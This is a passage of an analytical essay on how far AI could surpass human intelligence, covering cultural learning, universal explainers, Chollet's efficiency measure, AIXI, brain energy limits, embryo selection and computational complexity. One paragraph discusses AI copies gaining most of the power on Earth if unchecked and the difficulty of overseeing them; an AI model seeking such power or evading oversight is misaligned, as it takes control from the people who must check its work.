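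This is a good objection to measuring the intelligence of a species' members by the species' achievements. It removes one reason for expecting a high maximum, but it doesn't show that the maximum is low. The figure of 1.5 is also a guess. The obvious way to check it is to study people who grew up without language, but the known cases are few and terrible. Genie, an American girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation, also suffered severe abuse, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the lack of language.

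Language was also probably not the only gain of its kind. Writing let people learn from the dead and from strangers. Better number systems made arithmetic much easier, and people trained on an abacus can learn to calculate remarkably fast by imagining one. Each of these improved how people store, share or work with knowledge, and none required a new kind of brain. If there have already been several such gains, there may well be more.

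### The ability to learn from others

Culture depends partly on individual ability, because learning from other people is itself a cognitive skill. Henrich thinks the two rose together, because as useful knowledge accumulated, evolution favoured brains that could absorb, organise and pass on more of it.

Evolving to learn from others may also make animals better at solving problems alone, and orangutans provide some evidence for this. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos, whose species is the more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean orangutans kept in similar conditions. However, a difference between two species could have other causes.

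In Fay's paper-plane experiment, the students who saw four planes had better examples to choose from but copied them less accurately, probably because they couldn't keep so much in mind at once. This is further evidence that what a culture can pass on depends partly on how much each learner can hold in their head.

Henrich's formula supports the same point, because if learners copied twice as well, so that α fell from 6β to 3β, the break-even population would drop from about 227 to about 11. That restores much of the first step of the threshold argument. Civilisation probably does require a minimum ability, but a large part of it may be the ability to learn accurately from others rather than to reason on one's own.

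People also differ in how much they add. In Henrich's model, progress comes entirely from the few learners who surpass the best person of the previous generation. Raising the best result by 3β has the same effect on the next generation as making the population 20 times larger. The model overstates the role of individuals, since real inventions usually combine the work of many people. But it shows how progress could depend heavily on exceptional ability and very little on average ability. In that case T describes the inventors more than the typical member of the species, and a machine slightly better at inventing than the best human could be far more valuable than its small lead suggests.

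### Machines that copy what they know

Perhaps the best reply to the one-time-gain objection is that machines could share knowledge much better than people do. An experienced surgeon needs years to train a successor, and much of what the surgeon knows is never passed on. Genewein and colleagues point out that a computer can copy an AI system exactly, including everything it has learned. Copies can also pool experience. If 1,000 copies of a system each work on different cases for a day, engineers can average the changes that learning made to each copy and apply the result to them all.

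In the formula, exact copying removes the loss α. For the group of 1,000 with a hard craft, progress would be about five times as fast if the spread β stayed the same. But exact copying also removes the spread, and nothing improves without variation. A thousand identical systems may all make the same mistake and miss the same idea. They would still need to experiment, and in many fields experiments take time however quickly the systems share results.

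Genewein's team think that the culture of advanced AI systems could plausibly evolve much faster than human culture, but they mention two possible obstacles. A system may not be able to learn to decide well from a record of what another system did, since the record may leave out why that system acted as it did. They also report Neil Lawrence's argument that the limited rate of human speech is partly an advantage, because it forces people to condense their experience into general ideas. Machines that can exchange everything may have less need to form such ideas.

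Neither obstacle seems large enough to make human language the best possible way of sharing knowledge. One commenter on the essay goes further and applies the threshold argument to language, arguing that people must have a fairly primitive version because they would otherwise have taken off sooner. That inference has the same gap as the original argument. The practical differences between copying a memory and describing it are better evidence of language's limits.

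If copying and pooling are a second gain of the same kind, they support the last step of the threshold argument even on the cultural account. They also give AI room to surpass large organised groups, which lose a lot of knowledge when people misunderstand one another, retire or die.

The essay accepts that copying and speed would give AI systems most of the power on Earth if nobody kept them in check. A reply to it adds that a group of systems far cleverer than any group of people would be as hard to oversee as one overwhelming mind. The essayist largely agrees where a large group interacts freely for a long time, but says people could keep the copies apart and still get useful work from them. Keeping them apart would give up much of the benefit of pooling experience, and people would still have to check the work. Engineers can check an airliner that nobody fully understands because someone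 understands each part. The same approach would work for separate AI systems only if people could follow each piece of work and had time to check enough of the pieces.

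## Whether people already have the most general kind of intelligence

If language was a gain a species can make only once, it may have taken people to the highest possible level. The minimum ability needed for civilisation would then be close to the maximum in at least one important respect, and the last step of the threshold argument would fail. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people can already understand anything that any being could understand. Chollet has come to think there is a limit to how efficiently a mind can learn from experience, and that people are already near it.

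### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls people universal explainers. He means that people can understand anything in nature that any other mind can, given enough time and memory. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people could make up the difference by using computers. In his view, anyone who believes that there are truths people can never understand is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is not much better than believing in magic.

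The idea of universality comes from computing. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of the other machine. Apart from their limited memory, a phone and a supercomputer are both universal in this sense, so with enough storage and time, the phone could finish any calculation that the supercomputer can.

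But a universal system can be too inefficient to be practical. Tally marks and decimal numerals can both represent every whole number, but writing a million takes seven digits in decimal and a million strokes in tally marks.

Suppose that two universal machines look for a proof of the same theorem, and one needs an hour while the other needs a million years. They are equal by Turing's standard, but only the faster one is useful to someone who wants the proof.

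People are often in the position of the slower machine. In principle, anyone could do what a large language model does by working through its arithmetic with pencil and paper. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, without sleep, a person would need about 6,300 years to finish them.

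The person doing the sums wouldn't have to understand the answer either. Turing's proof is about following instructions, but Deutsch needs people to be able to come up with every explanation, and no theorem shows that they can. Computational universality is also surprisingly common. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that change colour according to a table with eight entries, can run any program if the row is long enough, and nobody thinks it understands anything. Deutsch answers that people are also creative, meaning that they can guess new explanations and criticise them. He doesn't claim to know how creativity works, so it is hard to tell whether it has a higher level.

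Even if he is right, universal explainers can still differ enormously in ability. Most adults would not have discovered general relativity in one lifetime, and probably not in ten. If they and Einstein were all universal explainers, Einstein's advantage was only one of degree, but without it nobody would have had the theory in 1915.

People might be unable to follow some of what a machine discovered, even though checking an idea usually takes less work than finding it. On problems of ordinary size, a student can learn in an afternoon what took a genius years. But a proof with ten billion steps would take more than 300 years to read at one step a second, and some theorems have no short proof.

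So Deutsch may well be right that people could eventually understand anything that can be explained. That would be a good reason to stop likening the gap between people and future machines to the gap between ants and people, at least in what each could ever understand. But it would not limit how much more than a person a machine could work out in a year.

### LeCun against Hassabis

Two of the best-known people in AI argued over much the same point in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He says human intelligence is highly specialised and people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they can't search quickly through possible moves or hold enough of them in memory.

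Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he regards brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess and the 747.

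LeCun and three co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, but argue that this would hardly matter even if it were true, because people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People don't notice the rest because they can't perceive their own blind spots. On this account, Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people.

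People can't solve most possible problems, but neither can machines, so counting such problems can't show that machines have room above people. For example, a rule might give a yes or a no for every setting of 300 switches. There are about 2 × 10^90 settings, so writing down a typical rule would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. No brain or computer could store such a rule or learn it from examples, because a typical rule has no pattern.

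Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has none for any single task. This assumes the tasks have little in common, but a student who learns algebra gets better at physics, accounting and engineering at once.

Chess is much better evidence, because programs already play it far better than Carlsen. But Hassabis can accept that evidence, since he attributes Carlsen's mistakes to limited time and memory. The two men seem to disagree mostly about whether to call something general when it could do a task only with resources it will never have, whereas headroom depends on the resources it does have.

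### Learning from little experience

Chollet's view doesn't depend on unlimited resources. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes intelligence from skill. A developer can give a program almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, so skill alone doesn't show how well the program copes with something new. Chollet defines intelligence instead as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Simplified, the contribution of each task is

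value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

averaged over the ways in which training might go. The value is how much we care about the task, and the skill is the level that the learner has to reach. Priors are the share of a good solution that the learner has from the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the learner would have to change its simplest successful training method a great deal to cope with the real task.

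Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The quick learner needs 0.3 units of experience, and the slow one needs 2.3 because it has to see the same thing many times. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the quick learner and 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 for the slow one, so the quick learner is five times as intelligent on this task.

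In 2019 Chollet saw no reason in advance to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and thought machines might exceed it. He compared human minds to human bodies, which can climb Everest and play basketball on Earth but could not survive in most of the universe. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They also handle shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

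Chollet's later view is less favourable to machines. In a post that Alex Towell quotes and criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares improving it to making a ball rounder instead of a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, there is little left to gain, and by Towell's account Chollet thinks people are already close to the bound. Machines would still have faster processing, much larger working memory and perfect recall, but Chollet thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

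Some tasks certainly have a limit of this kind. If someone picks one of a million objects at random, no player can be sure of identifying it in fewer than 20 yes-or-no questions, since 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities. A player who needs 25 questions is at 80% of the best possible efficiency, so a superintelligence could save only five, whereas a player who needs 2,000 is at 1%. The room for improvement therefore depends on how close people are to the limit, which the ball comparison doesn't establish.

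One piece of Towell's evidence is that people score about 85% on ARC, Chollet's own test. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Towell adds that AI systems score much lower, but this is out of date for the original test, on which OpenAI's o3 model reached 87.5% in December 2024. The human score measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a better mind could have found the same rules from one example instead of three. Chollet also designed the puzzles around knowledge that people are thought to be born with, so they are poorly suited to revealing human weaknesses.

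Towell accepts that people learn very efficiently from few examples, but only on the kinds of problem that our ancestors faced. The main objection is to the claim about tools, because a notebook can store 500 variables but its owner can still think about only a handful at once. There are about 1.5 million billion ways to choose seven variables from 500, and looking at every group, at one a second, would take 47 million years. A pattern that depends on all 500 variables might not show up in any of the groups.

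Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded where decades of human effort had not. It illustrates the limits of working memory well, but not efficient learning, because it trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. People also built AlphaFold, so whether it surpassed them depends on which tools people are allowed to use in the comparison.

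Speed alone could matter a great deal even if Chollet is right about efficiency. A machine that learned as much from each case as a good doctor, but worked a thousand times faster, could get through the cases of a 40-year career in about 15 days, though it would still have to wait for new patients and experiments. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. For anyone worried about what a machine could do, its final ability matters at least as much as how little practice it needed.

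In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but they see no reason for a limit to fall near the human range. It would take a measurement to show whether the limit is near that range, as Chollet argues, or far from it, as his critics argue.

### The best possible learner

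There is a mathematical theory of what the best possible learner would be like. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that doesn't refer to people at all:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, which can be anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a maze or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Σ means that we add up the results for every environment a computer could simulate.

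The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that nearly all environments need more than 100 bits, yet together they have almost no effect on the score. For example, if the rules of chess take 1,000 bits, going from hopeless to perfect at chess adds at most about 10^−301 to the score. Two agents with nearly equal scores could therefore differ greatly in useful ability.

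The same paper points out that the weights depend on the programming language. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, chess would get one of the largest weights. One can use a narrower set of environments, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains, but then somebody has to choose the set. Chollet rejects the idea of a single absolute scale and thinks a useful measure has to start from tasks that matter to people.

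The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, weighted as in the formula. After each observation it revises the weights by Bayes' rule, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores only when it expects to learn something useful.

Solomonoff induction, the part of AIXI that makes predictions, needs little data. Suppose the shortest program that prints an endless string of 0s and 1s is K bits long, and the predictor always bets on the symbol with more weight behind it. Each wrong bet removes at least half of the remaining weight, because at least that much was on the wrong symbol. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below that program's own weight of 2^(−K), so it can halve at most K times. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor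 will make at most 1,000 mistakes, even over trillions of symbols.

Genewein and colleagues explain that no method of prediction makes fewer mistakes than Solomonoff induction, averaged over all computable environments. So there is a limit to how efficiently anything can learn. Towell takes this to be the bound Chollet has in mind, but people are far from it on many strings. For example, a good encryption program can turn a short key into a stream of binary digits that looks random. Solomonoff induction would make at most a few thousand mistakes and then predict the stream perfectly, while a person would keep being wrong half the time.

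As far as anyone knows, every computer we could build would also fall short of AIXI, so we can't use AIXI to measure how much room there is above people. Following its rule exactly requires knowing what every possible program will eventually print. Turing proved that no procedure can always determine whether a program will finish, so no computer can run AIXI, however large it is. Computable versions exist and improve with more computation, but the simplest ones improve extremely slowly. Trying every 100-bit program at a billion billion programs a second would take about 40,000 years, and each extra bit would double that time.

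Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, so AIXI is not a ceiling for every task. A baby, for example, seems to expect objects to go on existing when they are out of sight, whereas AIXI would have to learn this from observation. People may therefore learn some ordinary things faster than AIXI and still be very bad at others, so it makes little sense to ask how close they are to the limit without naming the tasks.

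Genewein and colleagues still think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, especially if many systems work together. Their reasons have more to do with computers than with AIXI. AI systems can take in information faster than people, remember more of it, and run on better hardware as it becomes available.

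## What biology and physics leave unused

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the birth canal limits its size at birth. Computers have neither constraint. If the brain already gets nearly as much thinking out of its energy and space as physics allows, machines can surpass it mainly by using more of both. If it falls well short of that limit, they could also surpass it through better design.

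### Why brains don't keep growing

The obvious way to make a brain more powerful is to make it bigger, but a bigger brain needs more food. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a newborn's brain uses 65% of the body's energy at rest, compared with about a fifth in adults. A bigger head also makes birth harder, especially for a species that walks upright.

Evolution might have found a way round the problem of birth, but signals also take longer to cross a larger brain, because the axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, have to be longer. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling the thickness doubles the energy use and adds only about 40% to the speed. In a brain twice as wide as ours, axons would have to be four times as thick for signals to cross in the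 same time. They would also be twice as long, so each would use about eight times as much energy.

More neurons need more wiring too. Linking every pair among 1,000 neurons takes about 500,000 connections, and doubling the neurons to 2,000 raises that to about two million. No large brain comes close to linking every pair. As brains grow, they divide into more and more specialised areas, with dense wiring inside each area and few long connections between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks this specialisation is mostly a way of coping with too little wiring, though people used to take it as a mark of intelligence.

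Large primate brains hold more neurons than most other mammal brains of the same size because primate neurons stay small. A primate species with twice the brain mass of another has roughly twice as many neurons, whereas a rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60% more. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

Smaller neurons would save space and shorten the wiring, but would be noisier. A neuron produces its electrical pulses with ion channels, protein valves that let charged particles through. Heat opens and shuts these valves at random, so a neuron relies on many of them acting together. Their random errors partly cancel, but the relative noise falls only with the square root of the number of channels, so halving it takes four times as many. In an axon less than about 150 to 200 nanometres thick, a single channel that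 opens by accident can set off a false pulse. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin estimates that the brain's thinnest axons already misfire about six times a second. If they were slightly thinner, they would misfire more than 100 times a second.

Laughlin doubts there is a hard limit to what a brain can do, but he expects each improvement to require more resources and achieve less. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth adds that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals all have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, which may mean that evolution has little left to improve. This is reasonable evidence about brains made of neurons, but very weak evidence about machines made of something else, because all these animals are built from the same kind of cell.

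### How far people themselves could improve

Von Neumann's brain was of normal size, which suggests that the average brain is not at the limit of the human design. Some of the difference in cognitive ability between people is genetic, so one can estimate how much higher ability could go with gene variants that people already carry.

Fertility doctors often produce several embryos and implant only one. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, examines what would happen if parents always chose the embryo with the best genes for intelligence. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated 10 million couples and found that the best of ten embryos averaged 11.5 IQ points above one picked at random.

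A short formula gives the same result:

gain = 15 × m × √(v/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of the variance in IQ that the genetic prediction accounts for. We halve v because only half of the genetic variance lies between siblings. The last term, m, is how many standard deviations above the average the best of several random draws tends to be. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. If genes account for half of the variance and doctors can predict their effects perfectly, v is 0.5, the square root of v/2 is also 0.5, and the gain is 15 × 1.54 × 0.5, or about 11.5 points.

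Later estimates are lower, mainly because they use a smaller v. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* counts only common genetic variants, which are the ones the usual methods can detect. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that even the best possible score based on these variants would work less well within families. Part of such scores' apparent success comes from family background, which siblings share. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) used the scores available at the time and assumed five embryos, the typical number from one round of treatment.

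| Assumption | v | Embryos | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 50% | 10 | 11.5 |
| Common variants only | 33% | 10 | 9 |
| Best possible score within families | 14% | 10 | 6 |
| Scores available in 2019 | about 4% | 5 | 2.5 |

Increasing the number of embryos from ten to 1,000 would only about double the gain, because it raises m from 1.54 to 3.24. Better scores would help more. The score in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* explains 12% of the variance in general cognitive ability at age 25. Using it to choose among ten embryos would add 5.7 points if it predicted differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers, which is unlikely.

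There may also be side effects. In Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the team that made the 2019 estimate warns that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with a higher risk of anorexia and autism. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* cites research linking higher IQ to Parkinson's disease.

A single round of embryo selection is limited to the gene combinations that two parents happen to produce. Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeated selection, in which a laboratory would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and choose again. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations in a fairly short time. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells.

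A simple model shows why the theoretical limit is so high. Suppose that 1,000 genes affect ability by the same small amount, and that each has a helpful and an unhelpful version, which are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so inheriting them is like tossing 2,000 coins. The average person gets 1,000 helpful copies, with a standard deviation of about 22. Someone with all 2,000 would be about 45 standard deviations above average, which will never happen by chance.

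Real ability would almost certainly stop rising long before that, because genes interact and the limits on energy, wiring and noise would still apply. Farm animals show that selective breeding can produce large changes, but also harm. Breeders have made meat chickens more than four times as heavy at eight weeks as a breed from 1957, but the birds are prone to leg and heart problems. A few standard deviations of room in the human design seems quite plausible, though this is a guess that nobody should test by experiment. Present-day embryo selection would capture only a small part of that room.

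### How much computing the brain does

The usual unit for comparing brains with machines is the floating-point operation, a single addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and tried to estimate how many of these operations a second a computer would need to do everything a brain can do.

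The method Carlsmith trusts most starts with the brain's synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. There are roughly 10^14 to 10^15 of them. If each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, imitating them all takes 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%.

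These figures describe how much computing power would be enough, and the minimum could be far lower. A pocket calculator has a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power but multiplies better than any person, because it doesn't work like a brain. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and the right software, which may be very hard to write.

Computers passed his central figure some time ago. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists Nvidia's 2024 B200 chip at a peak of about 4 × 10^15 operations a second. But the chip draws about 1,000 watts, 50 times as much as a brain.

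### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase information. A bit of memory holds a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For W equally likely states, it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Going from two states to one therefore lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2.

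The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the memory loses. At temperature T, that means giving off at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A 20-watt device uses 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 20/(2.9 × 10^−21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits a second.

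This figure is in erased bits and Carlsmith's 10^15 is in arithmetic operations, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that the brain is seven million times less efficient than physics allows. Adding two 16-bit numbers and discarding the originals turns 32 bits into about 16, so it erases at least 16. A real chip also erases many intermediate results. If one operation erased 10,000 bits in all, 20 watts would support only 7 × 10^17 operations a second, and the factor of seven million would shrink to 700. A computer that never erased anything, however, would not be subject to the limit.

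Operations in a brain differ from operations on a chip. A chip is rated by how many calculations it can do on any numbers a programmer supplies, while a synapse performs only its own specific function. One commenter in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* calls the two kinds of operation "fundamentally incomparable".

Landauer's limit is more useful as a rough cap on the computation needed to imitate the brain. If that takes no more than one operation for every bit the brain erases, 7 × 10^21 operations a second should be enough. The real requirement is probably much lower. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert expects estimates based on the limit to be substantially too high, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess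 Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the limit, although some processes in living cells are very efficient.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limits for a device of its size. Yudkowsky had put the gap at a factor of about a million. Cannell thinks such estimates leave out what a working computer has to do.

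A switch needs more energy than Landauer's minimum partly because it has to be reliable. By Cannell's figures, a switch that uses roughly the minimum gives the wrong result 49% of the time, which is close to chance. With about five times the energy, the error rate falls to 1%. A chip with billions of switches needs a far lower error rate than that, and he estimates that the practical requirement is about 50 times the minimum.

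Synapses also have to be fairly precise. Cannell treats each one as a device that multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. The signal consists of charged particles, whose number varies at random. A count of 100,000 typically varies by about 316, or 0.3%, which is just precise enough to distinguish 256 levels. He therefore allows about 100,000 particles for each of the more precise multiplications, which would use between 0.1 and 1 watt across the whole brain.

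Cannell estimates that wiring adds another 0.1 to 1 watt, assuming that a signal uses at least a minimum amount of energy for every nanometre it travels. This brings his total to between 0.2 and 2 watts, compared with the roughly 10 watts he attributes to the brain.

He defends the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a computer's clock. But energy use rises in proportion to speed, so a brain-like device that used 10 watts at the brain's pace would need 10 megawatts to run a million times faster, and if it were packed into a skull it would be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

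DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that physics doesn't require any of this extra energy. A reliable switch needs a lot of energy to hold its state, but a well-designed machine could recover most of it when erasing the bit. Multiplication doesn't have to use analogue signals either. DaemonicSigil puts the physical minimum for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers at less than 0.32 electronvolts of energy, whereas Cannell's analogue version needs about 6,000. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

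Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy in each switch and wire as heat. He agreed that he should say so more consistently. Machines that recover the energy are possible in theory, but he thinks they would be large, slow and sensitive to noise, and hardly anyone is trying to build them.

That concession settles much of the dispute, but critics also doubt the narrower claim. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, one commenter points out that a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on a single pulse, then has to pump them back. Thousands of ions also flow in and out of the neuron, and each of these steps wastes energy. Cannell replies that the synapse also stores a strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it as the brain learns. The commenter still sees no reason for that to take thousands of molecules.

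Whether the brain's use of thousands of particles is wasteful depends on how much precision it needs. That many is reasonable if each synapse has to multiply to within a fraction of a percent using analogue signals, but most are wasted if a few rough levels would do. The contest didn't resolve this. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners, including DaemonicSigil, but the organiser chose them for bringing new technical arguments.

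Cannell may well be right that it would be hard to build a much better 10-watt computer out of ordinary wires and switches. This would be an important limit on robots, which have to carry their own power. But his argument covers only hardware, not the quality of the methods people use to think, and he accepts that brains are probably very inefficient at tasks people took up recently, such as multiplying large numbers.

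Efficiency matters much less for a machine plugged into the mains. Another commenter in the prize thread notes that an AI as able as a person could use 1,000 times the brain's power and still cost less in electricity than the local minimum wage. That is about 20 kilowatts, which costs three dollars an hour at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Cannell replies that the world generates less than five terawatts, enough for only 250 million such machines. That is still more machines than there are workers in the United States.

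### More power than a brain could ever use

Sharma calculates how much computing a civilisation could support:

operations per second = f × P × η

P is the total power available in watts, f is the fraction of it that goes to computing, and η is the number of operations per joule. For 2026, Sharma takes η to be 10^12, well below what chipmakers advertise, because real systems also use energy for cooling and moving data. To make the results easier to picture, Sharma divides them by 10^16 operations per second, a mid-range estimate for one brain that could be ten times too high or too low.

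One of Sharma's examples is a data centre that draws 1.2 gigawatts, as much power as 60 million brains. It can do 1.2 × 10^21 operations a second, equivalent to only about 120,000 brains, because its computers need 10,000 watts to match one 20-watt brain. If computers became as efficient as Sharma estimates the brain to be, the same site could match all 60 million.

Computing could also use far more energy than it does now. Data centres used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, and most of their work was not AI. By Sharma's figures, 1% of the world's energy would support about 20 million brain-equivalents with 2026 hardware, and all of it would support about two billion.

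We can't infer from this how able the resulting machines would be, and Sharma doesn't treat a brain-equivalent as a mind. Long-finned pilot whales have not surpassed people at mathematics, although by Cannell's figures they have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, compared with about 20 billion in people.

AI training is another reason not to assume that ability grows in proportion to computation or energy. Sharma estimates that the largest training runs of 2026 take about 3 × 10^26 operations. A brain doing 10^16 operations a second would need about 950 years to do as many, which is over 30 times the age of a 30-year-old. The run also uses about 16,000 times as much energy as a 30-year-old's brain has used since birth. The resulting systems know far more than any one person, but they are not 30 times better at everything, and it isn't clear what "30 times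 better" would mean.

Extra hardware helps most when a task divides into many parts that machines can work on at once, such as testing a million candidate drugs in simulation. It helps much less when each step can start only after the previous one finishes, or when each added item doubles the work. In the doubling case, a thousand times the hardware can handle only about ten more items.

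## What computational complexity rules out

Researchers in computational complexity theory study how the work a problem requires grows with its size. They try to find out which problems soon become too much work for any method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Some writers infer from their results that even a very advanced AI could do little more than people can.

### Easy to check, hard to find

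3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a row of switches can be set so that every rule in a list holds. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "A on, B off or C on", and holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. Many practical problems in chip design, scheduling and cryptography can be translated into 3-SAT, as Xu Yue (2026) explains in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, an article for China Science Daily.

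With 300 switches and 1,000 rules, checking whether a proposed setting works means looking up at most 3,000 switch positions. Trying every setting to find one that works could take 2^300 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

P is the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^2 or n^3. Sorting a list is in P. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP, and so is everything in P. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same class. If they are, then whenever a computer can check a solution in polynomial time, it can also find one in polynomial time.

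Another example, from Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking whether a given group of 300 qualifies is easy, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

This problem, 3-SAT and tens of thousands of others are NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for any of them would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. A small change to an NP-complete problem can put it in P. This happens if each rule names only two switches instead of three, as the consultant John D. Cook notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026).

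These classes describe the worst case, the hardest input of each size. A list of a million rules is easy to satisfy if no two share a switch, because you can satisfy each rule separately. If P and NP differ, every fast method for 3-SAT must fail on some lists, but it could still work on nearly all the lists anyone cares about.

Some problems are undecidable, which means no method solves them in every case, however long it runs. Turing's example was working out whether a given program will ever finish. Suppose a program H could always do this. We could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of H's answer. If H outputs "finishes", D runs for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

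### What faster hardware can do

Suppose that a method takes b^n steps for n switches. A computer that is S times faster can handle d more switches in the same time, where b^(n+d) = S × b^n. Solving for d gives

d = ln S / ln b

The table applies this to three methods for 3-SAT. The third column assumes a computer that takes a billion billion steps a second and runs for a day.

| Method | Steps | Switches in a day | Added by a million-fold speed-up |
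|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every setting | 2^n | 76 | 20 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer's method of 1985 | 1.618^n | 109 | 29 |
| Roughly the best guarantee before October 2026 | 1.3^n | 201 | 53 |

If a method takes n^2 steps, by contrast, a million-fold speed-up lets it handle problems 1,000 times as large.

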